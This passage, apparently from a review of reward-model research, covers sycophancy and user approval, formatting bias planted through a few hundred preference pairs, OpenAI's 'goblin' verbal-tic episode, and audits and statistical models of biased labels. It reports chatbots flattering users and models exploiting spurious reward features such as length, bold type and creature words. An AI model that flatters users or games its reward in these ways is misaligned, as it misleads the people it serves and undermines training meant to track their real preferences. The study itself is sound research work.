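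The best argument for taking approval at face value is that people are entitled to like a supportive assistant, and that a developer who overrules their ratings replaces their taste with its own. Two experiments by Naveed and Fain give this some support. In one, 200 participants discussed policy questions such as the four-day week with one of the four versions. The objective version scored 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the hard version, and 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the baseline. In the other, 198 participants revised emails with the model's help. The quality of the final emails did not differ detectably between versions, so frankness brought no measurable benefit in this task to offset its lower ratings in the discussions.

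On the other side, a person who asks whether an argument is sound wants an answer that depends on the argument. If the chatbot would have praised the argument anyway, the praise is no evidence that it is sound. Most people would value the praise less if they knew this, so their approval rests on a mistake. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. On this reading, a person's considered judgement is the one they would make if they knew how accurate the answer was, and a thumbs-up pressed on first reading is only a rough guide to it.

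The second argument is stronger for questions of fact and requests for criticism, and the first for matters of tone. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) supports treating tone and agreement separately. People saw obsequiousness in a chatbot as negative, excitement as positive, and uncritical agreement as neither inherently good nor bad. Naveed and Fain's experiments can't separate the effects of tone and agreement, because the objective version differed from the others in both. They also measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so the low ratings do not show that people prefer false answers.

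Users also probably do not want ever more agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 people make decisions in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the participant's leaning than one that did not. For a version instructed to be more sycophantic, the gap was 59 points. Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less willing to use it again. Naveed and Fain also found that neither of their agreeable versions earned significantly better ratings than the baseline.

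Approval may therefore rise with agreement up to a point and then level off or fall. A reward model trained mostly on answers below that point could learn that more agreement is always better, and optimising a chatbot against it would then make the chatbot agree more than its users like. The reward model would be wrong even if approval were the right measure of a good answer.

Sycophancy also did less damage in these decisions than most experts had expected. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% predicted that the chatbot would push people further toward their initial leanings. The ordinary chatbot moved people away from those leanings by 0.22 standard deviations on average, and it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that its useful information outweighed its bias. The more sycophantic version moved people less, so the bias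 did reduce the benefit. A sycophantic answer can still be better than no advice, and a rater who approves of it may be responding to its sycophancy or its usefulness.

A preference pair does not record why the rater preferred one response. A developer could use a written rubric to score sycophancy and subtract a penalty for it, but someone would first have to decide which kinds of agreement to penalise. People could instead rate the same answer before and after learning whether it was correct. This would give more direct evidence, because any change in the rating would show how much their initial approval depended on not knowing.

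## Formatting and word tics: OpenAI's goblin reward

Researchers could have guessed that reward models would favour length and flattery. A reward can also favour features nobody thought to check, such as bold type or the word "goblin", and training then makes them more common in a chatbot's answers.

### A few hundred pairs are enough

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, planted a preference for a format in a reward model. They started with 71,600 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of chatbot answers scored by GPT-4, and filtered out answers containing bold type or lists. They then added a small number of counterfactual pairs, each made up of an answer with the format and the same answer with the format removed. They always labelled the formatted version as better.

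They trained reward models on these mixtures and tested them on 200 pairs made the same way. A reward model unaffected by formatting would score the formatted version higher about half the time. Each column below is for models trained with planted pairs of that format only.

| Planted pairs | Scored the bold version higher | Scored the list version higher |
|---|---|---|
| none | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| about 100 (0.14%) | 61.0% | 71.5% |
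| about 250 (0.35%) | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| about 500 (0.70%) | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| about 1,000 (1.40%) | not reported | 79.5% |

With only 200 test pairs, differences of a few points may be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues attribute the 57.5% to a bias that remained after filtering, but another of their reward models, also trained after deleting formatted answers, scored 49.0%. The jumps to 71.5% and 88.0% are too large to be due to chance.

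Such a small number of pairs probably had this effect because nothing in the filtered data counteracted them. The two answers in a planted pair contain the same words, so the reward model can lower its loss on that pair only by basing its scores on the formatting. In MultiNLI, by contrast, the exceptions to the word-overlap heuristic had little effect because many more pairs supported the heuristic.

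A reward model can learn the same preference without any planted pairs. One trained on UltraFeedback with the formatted answers left in preferred the bold version 89.0% of the time and the list version 92.5% of the time. Yet in one edition of that dataset, bold type appears in 3.2% of preferred answers and 2.6% of rejected ones. Lists were also more common in the answers people preferred on Chatbot Arena. Across about 50,000 votes, 38.8% of the preferred answers contained a list, compared with 31.7% of the others. But the preferred answers were longer, so these counts don't show that voters cared about the lists themselves.

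When two answers have the same content, the formatted one wins even if the reward model scores it only a hundredth of a point higher, so a high win rate on matched pairs doesn't show that formatting adds much to the score. Testing whether formatting can outweigh content requires comparing answers that differ in content. Zhang and colleagues give two hand-picked examples with GPT-4 as the judge. In one, both answers correctly calculated the length of a building's shadow. GPT-4 chose the more rigorous answer, but switched to the other when it had bold type.

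### From the reward model to the chatbot

The researchers tested the planted preference's practical effect with a reward model trained on both kinds of planted pairs, 0.7% bold and 1.4% lists. This is more than the "less than 1%" in the paper's abstract, which describes the smaller doses that were enough to bias a reward model. When the model selected the best of up to 256 answers from Llama-3-8B (best-of-N selection), the share of chosen answers with bold type rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. These increases are modest, so the reward model was probably responding mostly to other features. A model that put bold type above everything else would have chosen a bold answer whenever one was available.

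Training had a larger effect. Three chatbots started from a version of Llama-3-8B that hardly ever used bold type. Two were trained with DPO. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote five answers, and those with the highest and lowest scores became a preference pair. One chatbot did this in a single round of 60,000 prompts. The other did it in three rounds of 20,000, and in each round the latest version wrote the answers and became the new reference model. The third chatbot was trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF.

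| Training | Answers with bold type | Answers with lists | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

Three rounds of training produced six times as much bold type as one round with the same total number of prompts. Each new round started from a chatbot that already used more bold type, and the penalty for moving away from the reference model no longer applied to the earlier change.

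The AlpacaEval win rate rose at the same time, so a developer who watched only that number would have seen steady progress. Some of the increase may also have come from formatting. AlpacaEval adjusts the win rate for length but not for bold type, and GPT-4, the judge, preferred the bold version in 89.5% of matched pairs.

The planted pairs may not explain all of the increase in bold type. The comparison includes no chatbot trained with the unaltered reward model. Another group's chatbot, trained from the same starting point with a reward model that nobody had tampered with, used bold type in 41.5% of its answers.

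Zhang and colleagues removed most of the preference in two ways, both of which require someone to identify the format first. They adapted ODIN to count bold words and list items instead of length, which lowered the preference for bold type from 89.0% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53.0%, with little loss of accuracy on RewardBench. Deleting every pair with a formatted answer reduced the bias about as well, but it removed 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate.

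### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) describes how ChatGPT began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into its metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but this did not look especially alarming at the time.

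*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a tic as a recurring expression that is only weakly tied to what the passage is meant to communicate. A word count alone can't identify one, because an answer to a question about folklore may need to mention goblins. When OpenAI later searched for other creatures, it counted raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

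The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where it was concentrated. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one of them, "Nerdy", had a system prompt that called for "playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so its responses used the word about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses did.

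The prompt explained part of this, but mentions of goblins had also become more common from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was contributing. It used Codex, its coding tool, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

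That percentage is the share of datasets that favoured creatures and does not measure the size of the advantage. The account also omits the number of datasets. The smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 in favour of creatures, and even that split would happen only about 1% of the time if each dataset were equally likely to go either way.

The comparison doesn't show whether the reward responded to the word or to the style around it. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with another noun in the same sentence would separate the two effects, as Zhang and colleagues did for bold type. OpenAI concludes that it unknowingly gave "particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures", but it doesn't report such a test.

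### Why the habit spread beyond Nerdy

OpenAI applied this reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, but it found that goblin mentions rose during training by nearly the same relative proportion without the prompt. To use invented numbers, if the share of answers mentioning goblins rose from 1% to 5% under Nerdy, it might have risen from 0.01% to 0.05% elsewhere. The habit would then have spread widely but still be far more common under Nerdy, as it was in ChatGPT.

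Some spread of a habit from one prompt to others is unsurprising, since the same parameters produce the answers under every prompt. How far it spreads seems to depend on the prompt used in training. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small open models on answers that always included the word "Goblin". They trained a separate copy under each of 15 system prompts and tested it under other prompts. The habit spread broadly when trained under "You are a helpful assistant", but when trained under some other prompts, it was mostly limited to the training prompt.

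They repeated this with three other behaviours, including sycophancy. Before training, they measured how much each prompt changed the model's internal representations compared with no system prompt. The larger the change, the more the behaviour stayed with that prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

After training under a prompt for a playful persona, the models mentioned goblins mostly under that prompt, where the rate was about 62 percentage points higher than the average under other prompts. This does not contradict OpenAI's finding, which concerns relative growth, but it suggests that training under one personality need not make a habit common everywhere. The experiment trained models to imitate example answers rather than using reinforcement learning, and the models were much smaller than ChatGPT's, so it is only a rough guide to what happened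 in ChatGPT.

### Outputs that became training data

OpenAI describes a second way for the habit to spread, through a feedback loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The model uses that word more often in the answers it writes during reinforcement learning.
4. Developers use some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
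5. The model learns to imitate them and produces the word even more readily.

During reinforcement learning, the preference for goblins is in the reward, which a developer can switch off. After the fourth step, that may not stop the habit, because the answers have become examples to imitate. A model trained on them can pick up the word even if no reward favours it, and if the examples come without the Nerdy prompt, nothing ties the word to that personality.

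Reuse can also make a small advantage compound. Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain a certain word, and reinforcement learning triples the odds, raising the share to 2.9%. If the next model learns from those answers and goes through the same reinforcement learning, the share rises to 8.3%, and then to 21% in the model after that. If every model started from the original data, the share would stay at 2.9%. The three rounds of DPO had a similar effect on bold type. Real fine-tuning data also include text from other sources, which would slow the growth.

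A reward can reinforce an oddity even when nothing in the reward favours it. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes short bursts of random tokens in a language model's reasoning. The bursts mostly had little effect on the text that followed, so the model could still succeed at the task. The report found that the gibberish was likely to reinforce itself because some of the successful reasoning contained it. The reward applied to the whole text, including the gibberish.

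OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered out data containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". Although GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, it used these words more than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. OpenAI doesn't specify whether GPT-5.5's own reinforcement learning included the faulty reward, so the old outputs in its fine-tuning data are a likely cause, but perhaps not the only one.

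OpenAI added an instruction for GPT-5.5 in Codex not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice in the prompt, and the public could read it on GitHub before OpenAI explained it. Such an instruction can suppress the word without removing the learned tendency to use it.

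### What OpenAI's account leaves out

Outside researchers cannot check OpenAI's account against the training data, as was true of the GPT-4o update a year earlier. OpenAI gives no absolute rates. A rise of 175% could mean that goblins went from 4 to 11 answers in a million, or from 4 to 11 in a thousand, and only the second would be obvious to many users. OpenAI also does not report a training run that removed only the reward or only the reused outputs, so the contribution of each is unknown.

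The evidence for what caused the goblin mentions is still better than for most verbal tics. A study cited by Wu and colleagues examined 21 words that are unusually common in AI-written scientific abstracts. It identified preference training as a plausible contributor but could not establish the mechanism. OpenAI, by contrast, found a particular reward that favoured the goblin words and saw mentions rise during training.

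OpenAI does not explain how it built the Nerdy reward, which is the largest gap in its account. People may have compared answers and chosen the ones with creatures, in which case the bias was in the labels. A language model may have scored answers against a written description of the personality, in which case the flaw was in the wording or in the scoring model's own biases. Or a reward model may have learned from a small set of playful examples in which goblins were common by chance, much as another reward model learned to favour bold type from a few hundred pairs. Removing the reward works in all three cases, but a developer who wanted to keep the playful personality without the goblins would need to know which one applied.

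## What reward models use compared with what people prefer

A reward model that favours goblins or bold type may have copied a preference in its raters' labels, amplified a slight one, acquired one the raters did not have, or kept one from the language model it started as. Telling these possibilities apart requires comparing the model's choices with people's choices on the same answers. Three audits have tried this in different ways.

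### Exaggerating one feature at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, by which they mean many broad claims in place of a few specific ones. For each feature, they had GPT-4o make 100 counterfactual pairs in three steps:

1. Write an answer to a question.
2. Rewrite the answer to exaggerate the feature, for instance by adding technical terms.
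3. Rewrite the result to remove the feature again.

Each pair consists of the versions from steps 2 and 3. The researchers left out the original answer because a language model also makes unintended changes when it rewrites a text, and these might affect the reward model's score. Both versions in a pair have been through the rewriter, so the effects of these changes should roughly cancel.

Three people compared the versions in each pair, and the majority choice counted as the human preference. For vagueness, the three were the researchers themselves, because the questions needed specialist knowledge. Four reward models then scored the same pairs. Their developers had trained all four on Skywork, a public collection of preference pairs.

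| Feature | Reward models chose the exaggerated version | People chose it | Model and majority disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about as often | 12.6% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | under 44% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | over 50% |
| Sycophancy | slightly less often than people | about 50% | 40.6% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often | over 50% |

The limit for length follows from the other figures and the average. The reward models chose the exaggerated version in more than 60% of pairs and disagreed with people in 39.4%. The 60% is a poor measure of error because it includes lists that people also liked. Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the amount of each feature with the choices. The average correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model, so on average people were slightly less likely to choose answers with more of these features, while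 the model was more likely to choose them.

Part of the 39.4% comes from disagreement among the raters. On a scale where a unanimous vote counts as 100% and a two-to-one vote as 67%, their agreement on length pairs was 71.9%, below the 75% expected if three people voted at random. Another three people might well have reached the opposite majority on any single length pair. The overall rates are more reliable because they average over about 90 pairs, and the 26-point gap between models and people is too large to be chance.

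The pairs also differ in ways other than the intended feature. In one example, the longer answer about exercise adds new information, a recommendation of 30 minutes a day. In another, the vague answer is a series of labelled points, so a preference for structure could explain some of the apparent preference for vagueness.

### Where the training labels came from

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one answer was structured, it was labelled as the preferred one 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one answer contained jargon.

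The result for jargon is more puzzling. When rewritten pairs isolated the jargon, people chose the jargon version only 20.9% of the time, while the reward models chose it nearly half the time. A likely reason is that technical terms in ordinary data often appear in answers that are better for other reasons. The training labels don't support a similar explanation for length, because the correlation between length and label was about the same in the training sample as on the rewritten pairs, where people mostly chose the shorter version.

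Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the training labels as human preferences, but most of them are not. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the dataset, reports that in the first release, 73% of the 81,973 pairs were labelled using scores from another reward model, ArmoRM, 10% by GPT-4 and 17% by people. The audited models were trained on a later version, in which the shares may differ. A tilt toward lists or jargon in these labels could come from ArmoRM, so the comparison cannot establish that the models amplified a human preference.

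The collection also contains an artifact that none of the five features captures. *RM-R1* (2025) reports that in about 30% of the pairs, mostly on mathematics and code, the rejected answers consistently contain a marker from the chat format and the preferred answers do not. A reward model can classify these pairs correctly from the marker alone. Once it does, the pairs contribute almost nothing to the loss, and the model learns little from them about what makes an answer good. Its scores for ordinary answers, which lack the marker, then depend mainly on what it learned from the other 70%.

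### A repair that penalises the feature

To reduce the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 new pairs per feature. Each new pair kept the preferred answer from an existing pair and replaced the rejected one with a version that GPT-4o had rewritten to exaggerate the feature. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Feature | Chose the exaggerated version | Disagreed with people | 95% interval for the change in disagreement |
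|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. But only the improvements for jargon and vagueness were clearly larger than chance would explain. Training on a combined set of 1,500 new pairs, 500 each for length, jargon and vagueness, gave similar results. It reduced how often the model chose the longer version from 60.1% to 45.2%, still well above the 33.7% for people.

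The method can't stop at the level of a feature that people prefer, because the exaggerated version loses in every new pair. The reward model therefore learns to penalise the feature even where people like it, as they did with lists. This may be why disagreement rose slightly for structure and sycophancy, though both increases could be due to chance. GPT-4o also wrote the exaggerated answers for both the training and the test pairs, using the same rewriting instructions, so some of the gain on jargon may come from recognising how GPT-4o adds it. The film-review edits had the same weakness.

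### Choices a model can fit but not predict

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, did not rewrite any answers. They asked which human choices a reward model gets right only after training on them. Their measure, counterfactual memorisation (CM), is the difference between two average probabilities that the model gives to the rater's choice:

$$\text{CM} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l)\mid \text{pair in training data}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l)\mid \text{pair held out}\big]$$

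Suppose a model gives the rater's choice a probability of 90% after training on the pair and 85% after training without it. CM is then 0.05, and the model mostly relies on what it learned from other pairs. If the probabilities are 90% and 30%, CM is 0.60. The model's general rules favour the other response, and it has memorised this pair as an exception.

Estimating both averages takes many training runs. Verhoeven and colleagues trained a reward model on each of 25 random subsets of the data, with every pair in 20 subsets and absent from five. They kept each person's pairs together, so a model could not learn a held-out person's taste from that person's other choices. They repeated this for two datasets:

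- PRISM has about 57,900 pairs from some 1,400 people, who rated chatbot answers from 1 to 100. The answers to a person's opening message came from a pool of 21 chatbots.
- The English part of Community Alignment has about 137,000 pairs from some 770 people, who chose the best of four answers by a single chatbot.

They then trained a small neural network to predict each pair's results from properties of the answers and raters, and measured how much each property contributed.

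The gap between a rater's scores for the two answers was one of the strongest predictors of memorisation. On PRISM, a wider gap made the reward models more accurate on training pairs but hardly helped on held-out ones. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models wastefully memorise easy pairs instead of the difficult ones they should memorise. Their training loss for PRISM partly explains this pattern, because it included the rating gap, a technique that helps on clearly separated pairs. The pattern also appeared on Community Alignment, where the loss did not include the gap, although they had to estimate the gap there from prompts that several people had answered. It is also doubtful that these pairs are easy. Someone who rates one political answer 95 and another 5 has a strong opinion, but a model with no information about that person may be unable to predict it.

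The strongest predictor on PRISM was which chatbot wrote the answers. The reward models never saw the chatbots' names, so they must have used differences in style or quality. They predicted held-out choices poorly when a person preferred an answer from a generally unpopular chatbot. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a dataset artifact, but the reward models ranked the chatbots much as the users did, with a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.85. Better chatbots generally write better answers, so recognising the chatbot is useful evidence of quality, though it misleads when a good chatbot writes a bad answer.

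The reward models may have relied on this evidence more than people did. One can rank the chatbots by the average score of their preferred answers, and separately by the average score of their rejected answers. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.69 when the scores were users' ratings and 0.80 when they came from the reward models.

In Community Alignment, the models did much worse on held-out pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these people's English or choice of topics, but nearly all of them had joined in a second recruitment wave aimed at less educated people. The researchers infer that the models memorised this trait, but the result has other possible explanations. A large enough model can memorise any choice, so CM is high whenever held-out accuracy is low, including when a group's preferences are unusual or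 its labels are noisy.

The findings on length agree with earlier work. The models predicted held-out choices well when people preferred the longer or more complex answer and badly when they preferred the simpler one. Among the PRISM pairs with the highest memorisation, the preferred answer was usually short, sometimes a single word.

These reward models had only one billion parameters. A check on PRISM using three billion parameters and fewer training runs gave strongly correlated results, but this is weak evidence about models ten times larger. Verhoeven and colleagues also trained for three passes through the data, although accuracy on new pairs was highest after one and then fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. A developer who stopped earlier would probably see less memorisation.

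### Scores before and after human feedback

A third approach compares a reward model with an earlier version of itself. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, used two small reward models from the OpenAssistant project. The earlier one had learned from three other datasets, and the later one had also learned from 160,800 pairs in Anthropic's preference data. GPT-4-turbo labelled each text for 19 features. Two were "target" features, helpfulness and harmlessness, which the data are meant to teach. The other 17 were "spoiler" features, such as eloquence and positive sentiment. A regression then estimated how many points each feature adds to the score:

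$$r(t) = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau\, t(\tau) + \varepsilon$$

Here t(τ) is 1 if text t has feature τ and 0 otherwise, $\alpha_i$ accounts for whatever the two texts in pair i have in common, and ε is the remaining error. This resembles the regression that Sharma and colleagues used to study sycophancy, except that the dependent variable is the reward model's score instead of the rater's choice.

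Training on the human choices in Anthropic's data raised the reward for harmlessness, an intended feature, from −0.85 to 2.09 points and lowered the reward for eloquence, an unintended one, from 1.40 to 0.81. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an eloquent answer's chance of beating an otherwise equal plain one fell from 80% to 69%. The earlier model had learned from other preference data, so its reward for eloquence did not necessarily come from pretraining.

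The later model still scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of the Anthropic pairs, which Revel and colleagues call "alignment resistance". Some of this disagreement may come from the labels rather than from the fault in the model that the name suggests. The model's 74% accuracy is close to the 72% that a far larger reward model achieved on part of the same data. Many of the labels may be close to arbitrary, since GPT-4-turbo's ratings showed no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of the pairs.

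When GPT-4-turbo had a preference, it agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs that the reward model got wrong both times. People may have mislabelled those pairs, or the two language models may share a tendency that people don't have. Revel and colleagues suggest that this tendency comes from pretraining, but they could not test this without access to the pretraining data.

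### Preferences from before the preference data

A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model, with a new last layer that produces a score. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the pretrained model affects the scores. Ten leading reward models, all built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, scored single words as answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

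Reward models built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma gave relatively higher scores to words about relationships, such as "friends". In one comparison, the top answer was a form of "Freedom" for a Llama-based model and "Love" for a Gemma-based one, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The underlying language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, even before instruction training. When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from different starting points on identical data, the difference proved "surprisingly durable".

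This is the clearest evidence for inheritance, because the preference data cannot explain a difference between models that learned from the same pairs. The difference may arise because many scoring rules fit the labels about equally well, as with the hundred copies of BERT, and the starting model makes some of them easier to learn. The experiment covers only one-word answers to questions of taste, so it does not show that a preference for length or jargon comes from pretraining. Bharadwaj and colleagues studied two Gemma-based and two Llama-based models trained on the same data. Comparing the two families would be a first test of that, but their main results average over all four models.

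### Amplified, invented or inherited

The relationship between what reward models use and what people prefer seems to differ by feature. Reliance on a chatbot's identity looks like amplification, since users had similar preferences and the reward models applied them more consistently. With jargon, the models seem to have learned to reward something that accompanies good answers, which is closer to a spurious feature in the original sense. The Skywork audit shows a length preference that people did not share on the same pairs, but it cannot determine whether that preference was inherited or arose in the model.

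Neither audit found that reward models favored sycophantic answers more than people did. In the Skywork audit, the models chose the agreeable version slightly less often than people did. Verhoeven and colleagues' models were less accurate on held-out pairs when only the preferred answer accepted the user's framing without question, which suggests that the models undervalued such answers.

Using language models as annotators weakens some of this evidence more than the rest. Verhoeven and colleagues used automatic tools to measure 84 features per answer, including GPT-4.1-nano for refusals and sycophancy, but the rating gaps, chatbot identities and recruitment waves came from the datasets' own records. The problem is greater for SEAL because GPT-4-turbo labeled texts for both helpfulness and eloquence. If it tends to judge eloquent answers more helpful, the regression will attribute to helpfulness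 points that the reward model gave for eloquence. Revel and colleagues warn of this circularity and found that some labels depended on which language model assigned them.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. The models chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. A developer who used such judges to label preference pairs would put that bias into the training data. A reward model could then match its labels perfectly and still be more sycophantic than people want. An audit that used the same judges in place of people would not detect the problem.

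## Whether noisy and biased labels can reveal the intended features

If a reward model copied people's choices without amplifying or inventing any preference, whether it rewarded the intended features would depend on why people sometimes choose the worse answer. With more data, raters' random mistakes matter less, but the model learns any bias they share more precisely. A reward model that cannot measure quality well can also learn to reward a spurious feature from labels that contain no mistakes.

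### Random mistakes

Let p be the probability that a careful rater prefers answer A to answer B, and suppose that each recorded choice has a chance e of being the wrong way round, for instance because the rater pressed the wrong button. The recorded probability is then

$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

If a fraction e of raters' choices is flipped at random, the answer that careful raters usually prefer still wins most of the recorded choices as long as e is below one half, so enough votes will identify it. For example, when 20% of choices flip, a preference of 80% becomes 68%. The flips multiply the preferred answer's lead over 50% by 1 − 2e, which multiplies the number of votes needed by about 1/(1 − 2e)². A flip rate of 20% therefore requires 2.8 times as many votes, and a rate of 40% requires 25 times as many.

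Flipped labels do more damage if the reward model doesn't account for them. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer's chance of winning approaches 100% as its lead grows, but if 20% of labels are flipped, no answer can win more than 80% of the time. For example, a dataset might contain two kinds of pair. In one, the better answer leads by 1.39 points and careful raters choose it 80% of the time. In the other, it leads by 4.60 points and they choose it 99% of the time. The better answer also happens to use bold type in every pair, which the raters ignore.

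Without flips, the reward model with the lowest loss gives full weight to quality and none to bold type. When 20% of the labels are flipped, the better answer's recorded win rates in the two kinds of pair are 68% and 79.4%, which correspond to leads of 0.75 and 1.35 points. The lead in quality more than triples from the first kind of pair to the second, but the recorded lead less than doubles. The model can match both rates only by cutting the weight on quality to 0.19 and adding 0.50 points for bold type. It then scores a worse answer in bold 0.24 points above a slightly better one in plain type. More data of the same kind would not correct these weights.

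A developer who knows the flip rate can correct for it. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace the ordinary loss for a pair with

$$\frac{(1-e)\,\ell(y_w,y_l) - e\,\ell(y_l,y_w)}{1-2e}$$

where ℓ(a, b) is the DPO loss when a is the preferred response. Averaged over the random flips, this equals the ordinary loss on the correct labels, so in the example above it would restore the weight on quality to 1 and the weight on bold type to 0. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the resulting policy's shortfall still shrinks as data accumulate, at the usual rate of one over the square root of the number of pairs. The flips multiply the bound by 1/(1 − 2e), which is 1.7 at a flip rate of 20%.

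This is the most favourable case for learning from unreliable raters. It requires mistakes to be equally likely on every pair, and an estimate of how common they are. Disagreement between raters does not provide that estimate, because two people can disagree without either making a mistake.

### Biases that raters share

Now suppose that nobody presses the wrong button, but every rater is swayed by length. If Δq and Δℓ are the differences in quality and length between two answers, the chance of choosing the first is

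$$P = \sigma(\Delta q + 0.5\,\Delta\ell)$$

A reward model that fits these choices perfectly learns a weight of 1 for quality and 0.5 for length. An answer that is one unit better but three units shorter loses 62% of the time. Adding raters makes this error more likely, since a majority of 101 independent raters would choose the lower-quality answer more than 99% of the time.

No change to the loss can remove this bias using the labels alone. Raters who want the extra detail and value it at half a point per unit would make the same choice on every possible pair as raters whom length misleads, so no number of comparisons can show which group produced the data. The raters' preference for agreement is ambiguous in the same way. To resolve either ambiguity, a developer needs other evidence, such as how people choose after they have had time to check the answers.

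Many real mistakes fall between these two cases. If raters press the wrong button at random but also skim, and miss the merits of short answers more often than those of long ones, their error rate depends on length. Any one error looks random, but together the errors bias the reward model toward long answers.

### Perfect labels and a blurred view of quality

The remaining cause is in the reward model. Suppose the label is an answer's true quality, without error or bias. The model's two inputs are a measurement equal to quality plus random noise, and the answer's length, which has a correlation of 0.5 with quality. Quality, length and noise all have a variance of one, and the noise is unrelated to the other two.

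Least squares chooses the weights a on measured quality and b on length that predict the label with the smallest average squared error. They solve

$$2a + 0.5\,b = 1, \qquad 0.5\,a + b = 0.5$$

which gives a = 0.43 and b = 0.29. The 2 is the variance of measured quality, half of it noise. Without the noise, the 2 becomes a 1 and the solution is a = 1 and b = 0. The table shows how the weights change with the amount of noise.

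| Variance of the noise | Weight on measured quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

The model puts weight on length because length helps it estimate what it cannot observe directly. With a noise variance of one, using length lowers the average squared error from 0.50 to 0.43. If length later stops correlating with quality, the error rises to 0.59, and if the correlation reverses, it rises to 0.76. Adding random noise to the labels would leave both weights unchanged, but estimating them would take more data.

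A reward model that cannot recognise a correct proof may still detect that a proof is long and tidy, and those features do predict correctness in many datasets. The remedy is a model that recognises correct proofs more reliably, so this cause of reliance on spurious features may weaken as the underlying language models improve. Retraining only the last layer worked for bird photographs, but it would not help a model that cannot recognise a correct proof.

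Learned rewards have failed in similar ways in experiments on simulated robots. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on preferences between recorded behaviours. Some models predicted new preferences almost without error, yet robots trained to maximise their scores performed badly. Irrelevant features, noise in the preferences and missing information about the robot's surroundings could each make the problem worse. Optimisation also drove the robots into situations the training data did not cover, where the learned reward was high but the true reward was low.

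### A theorem about spurious weights

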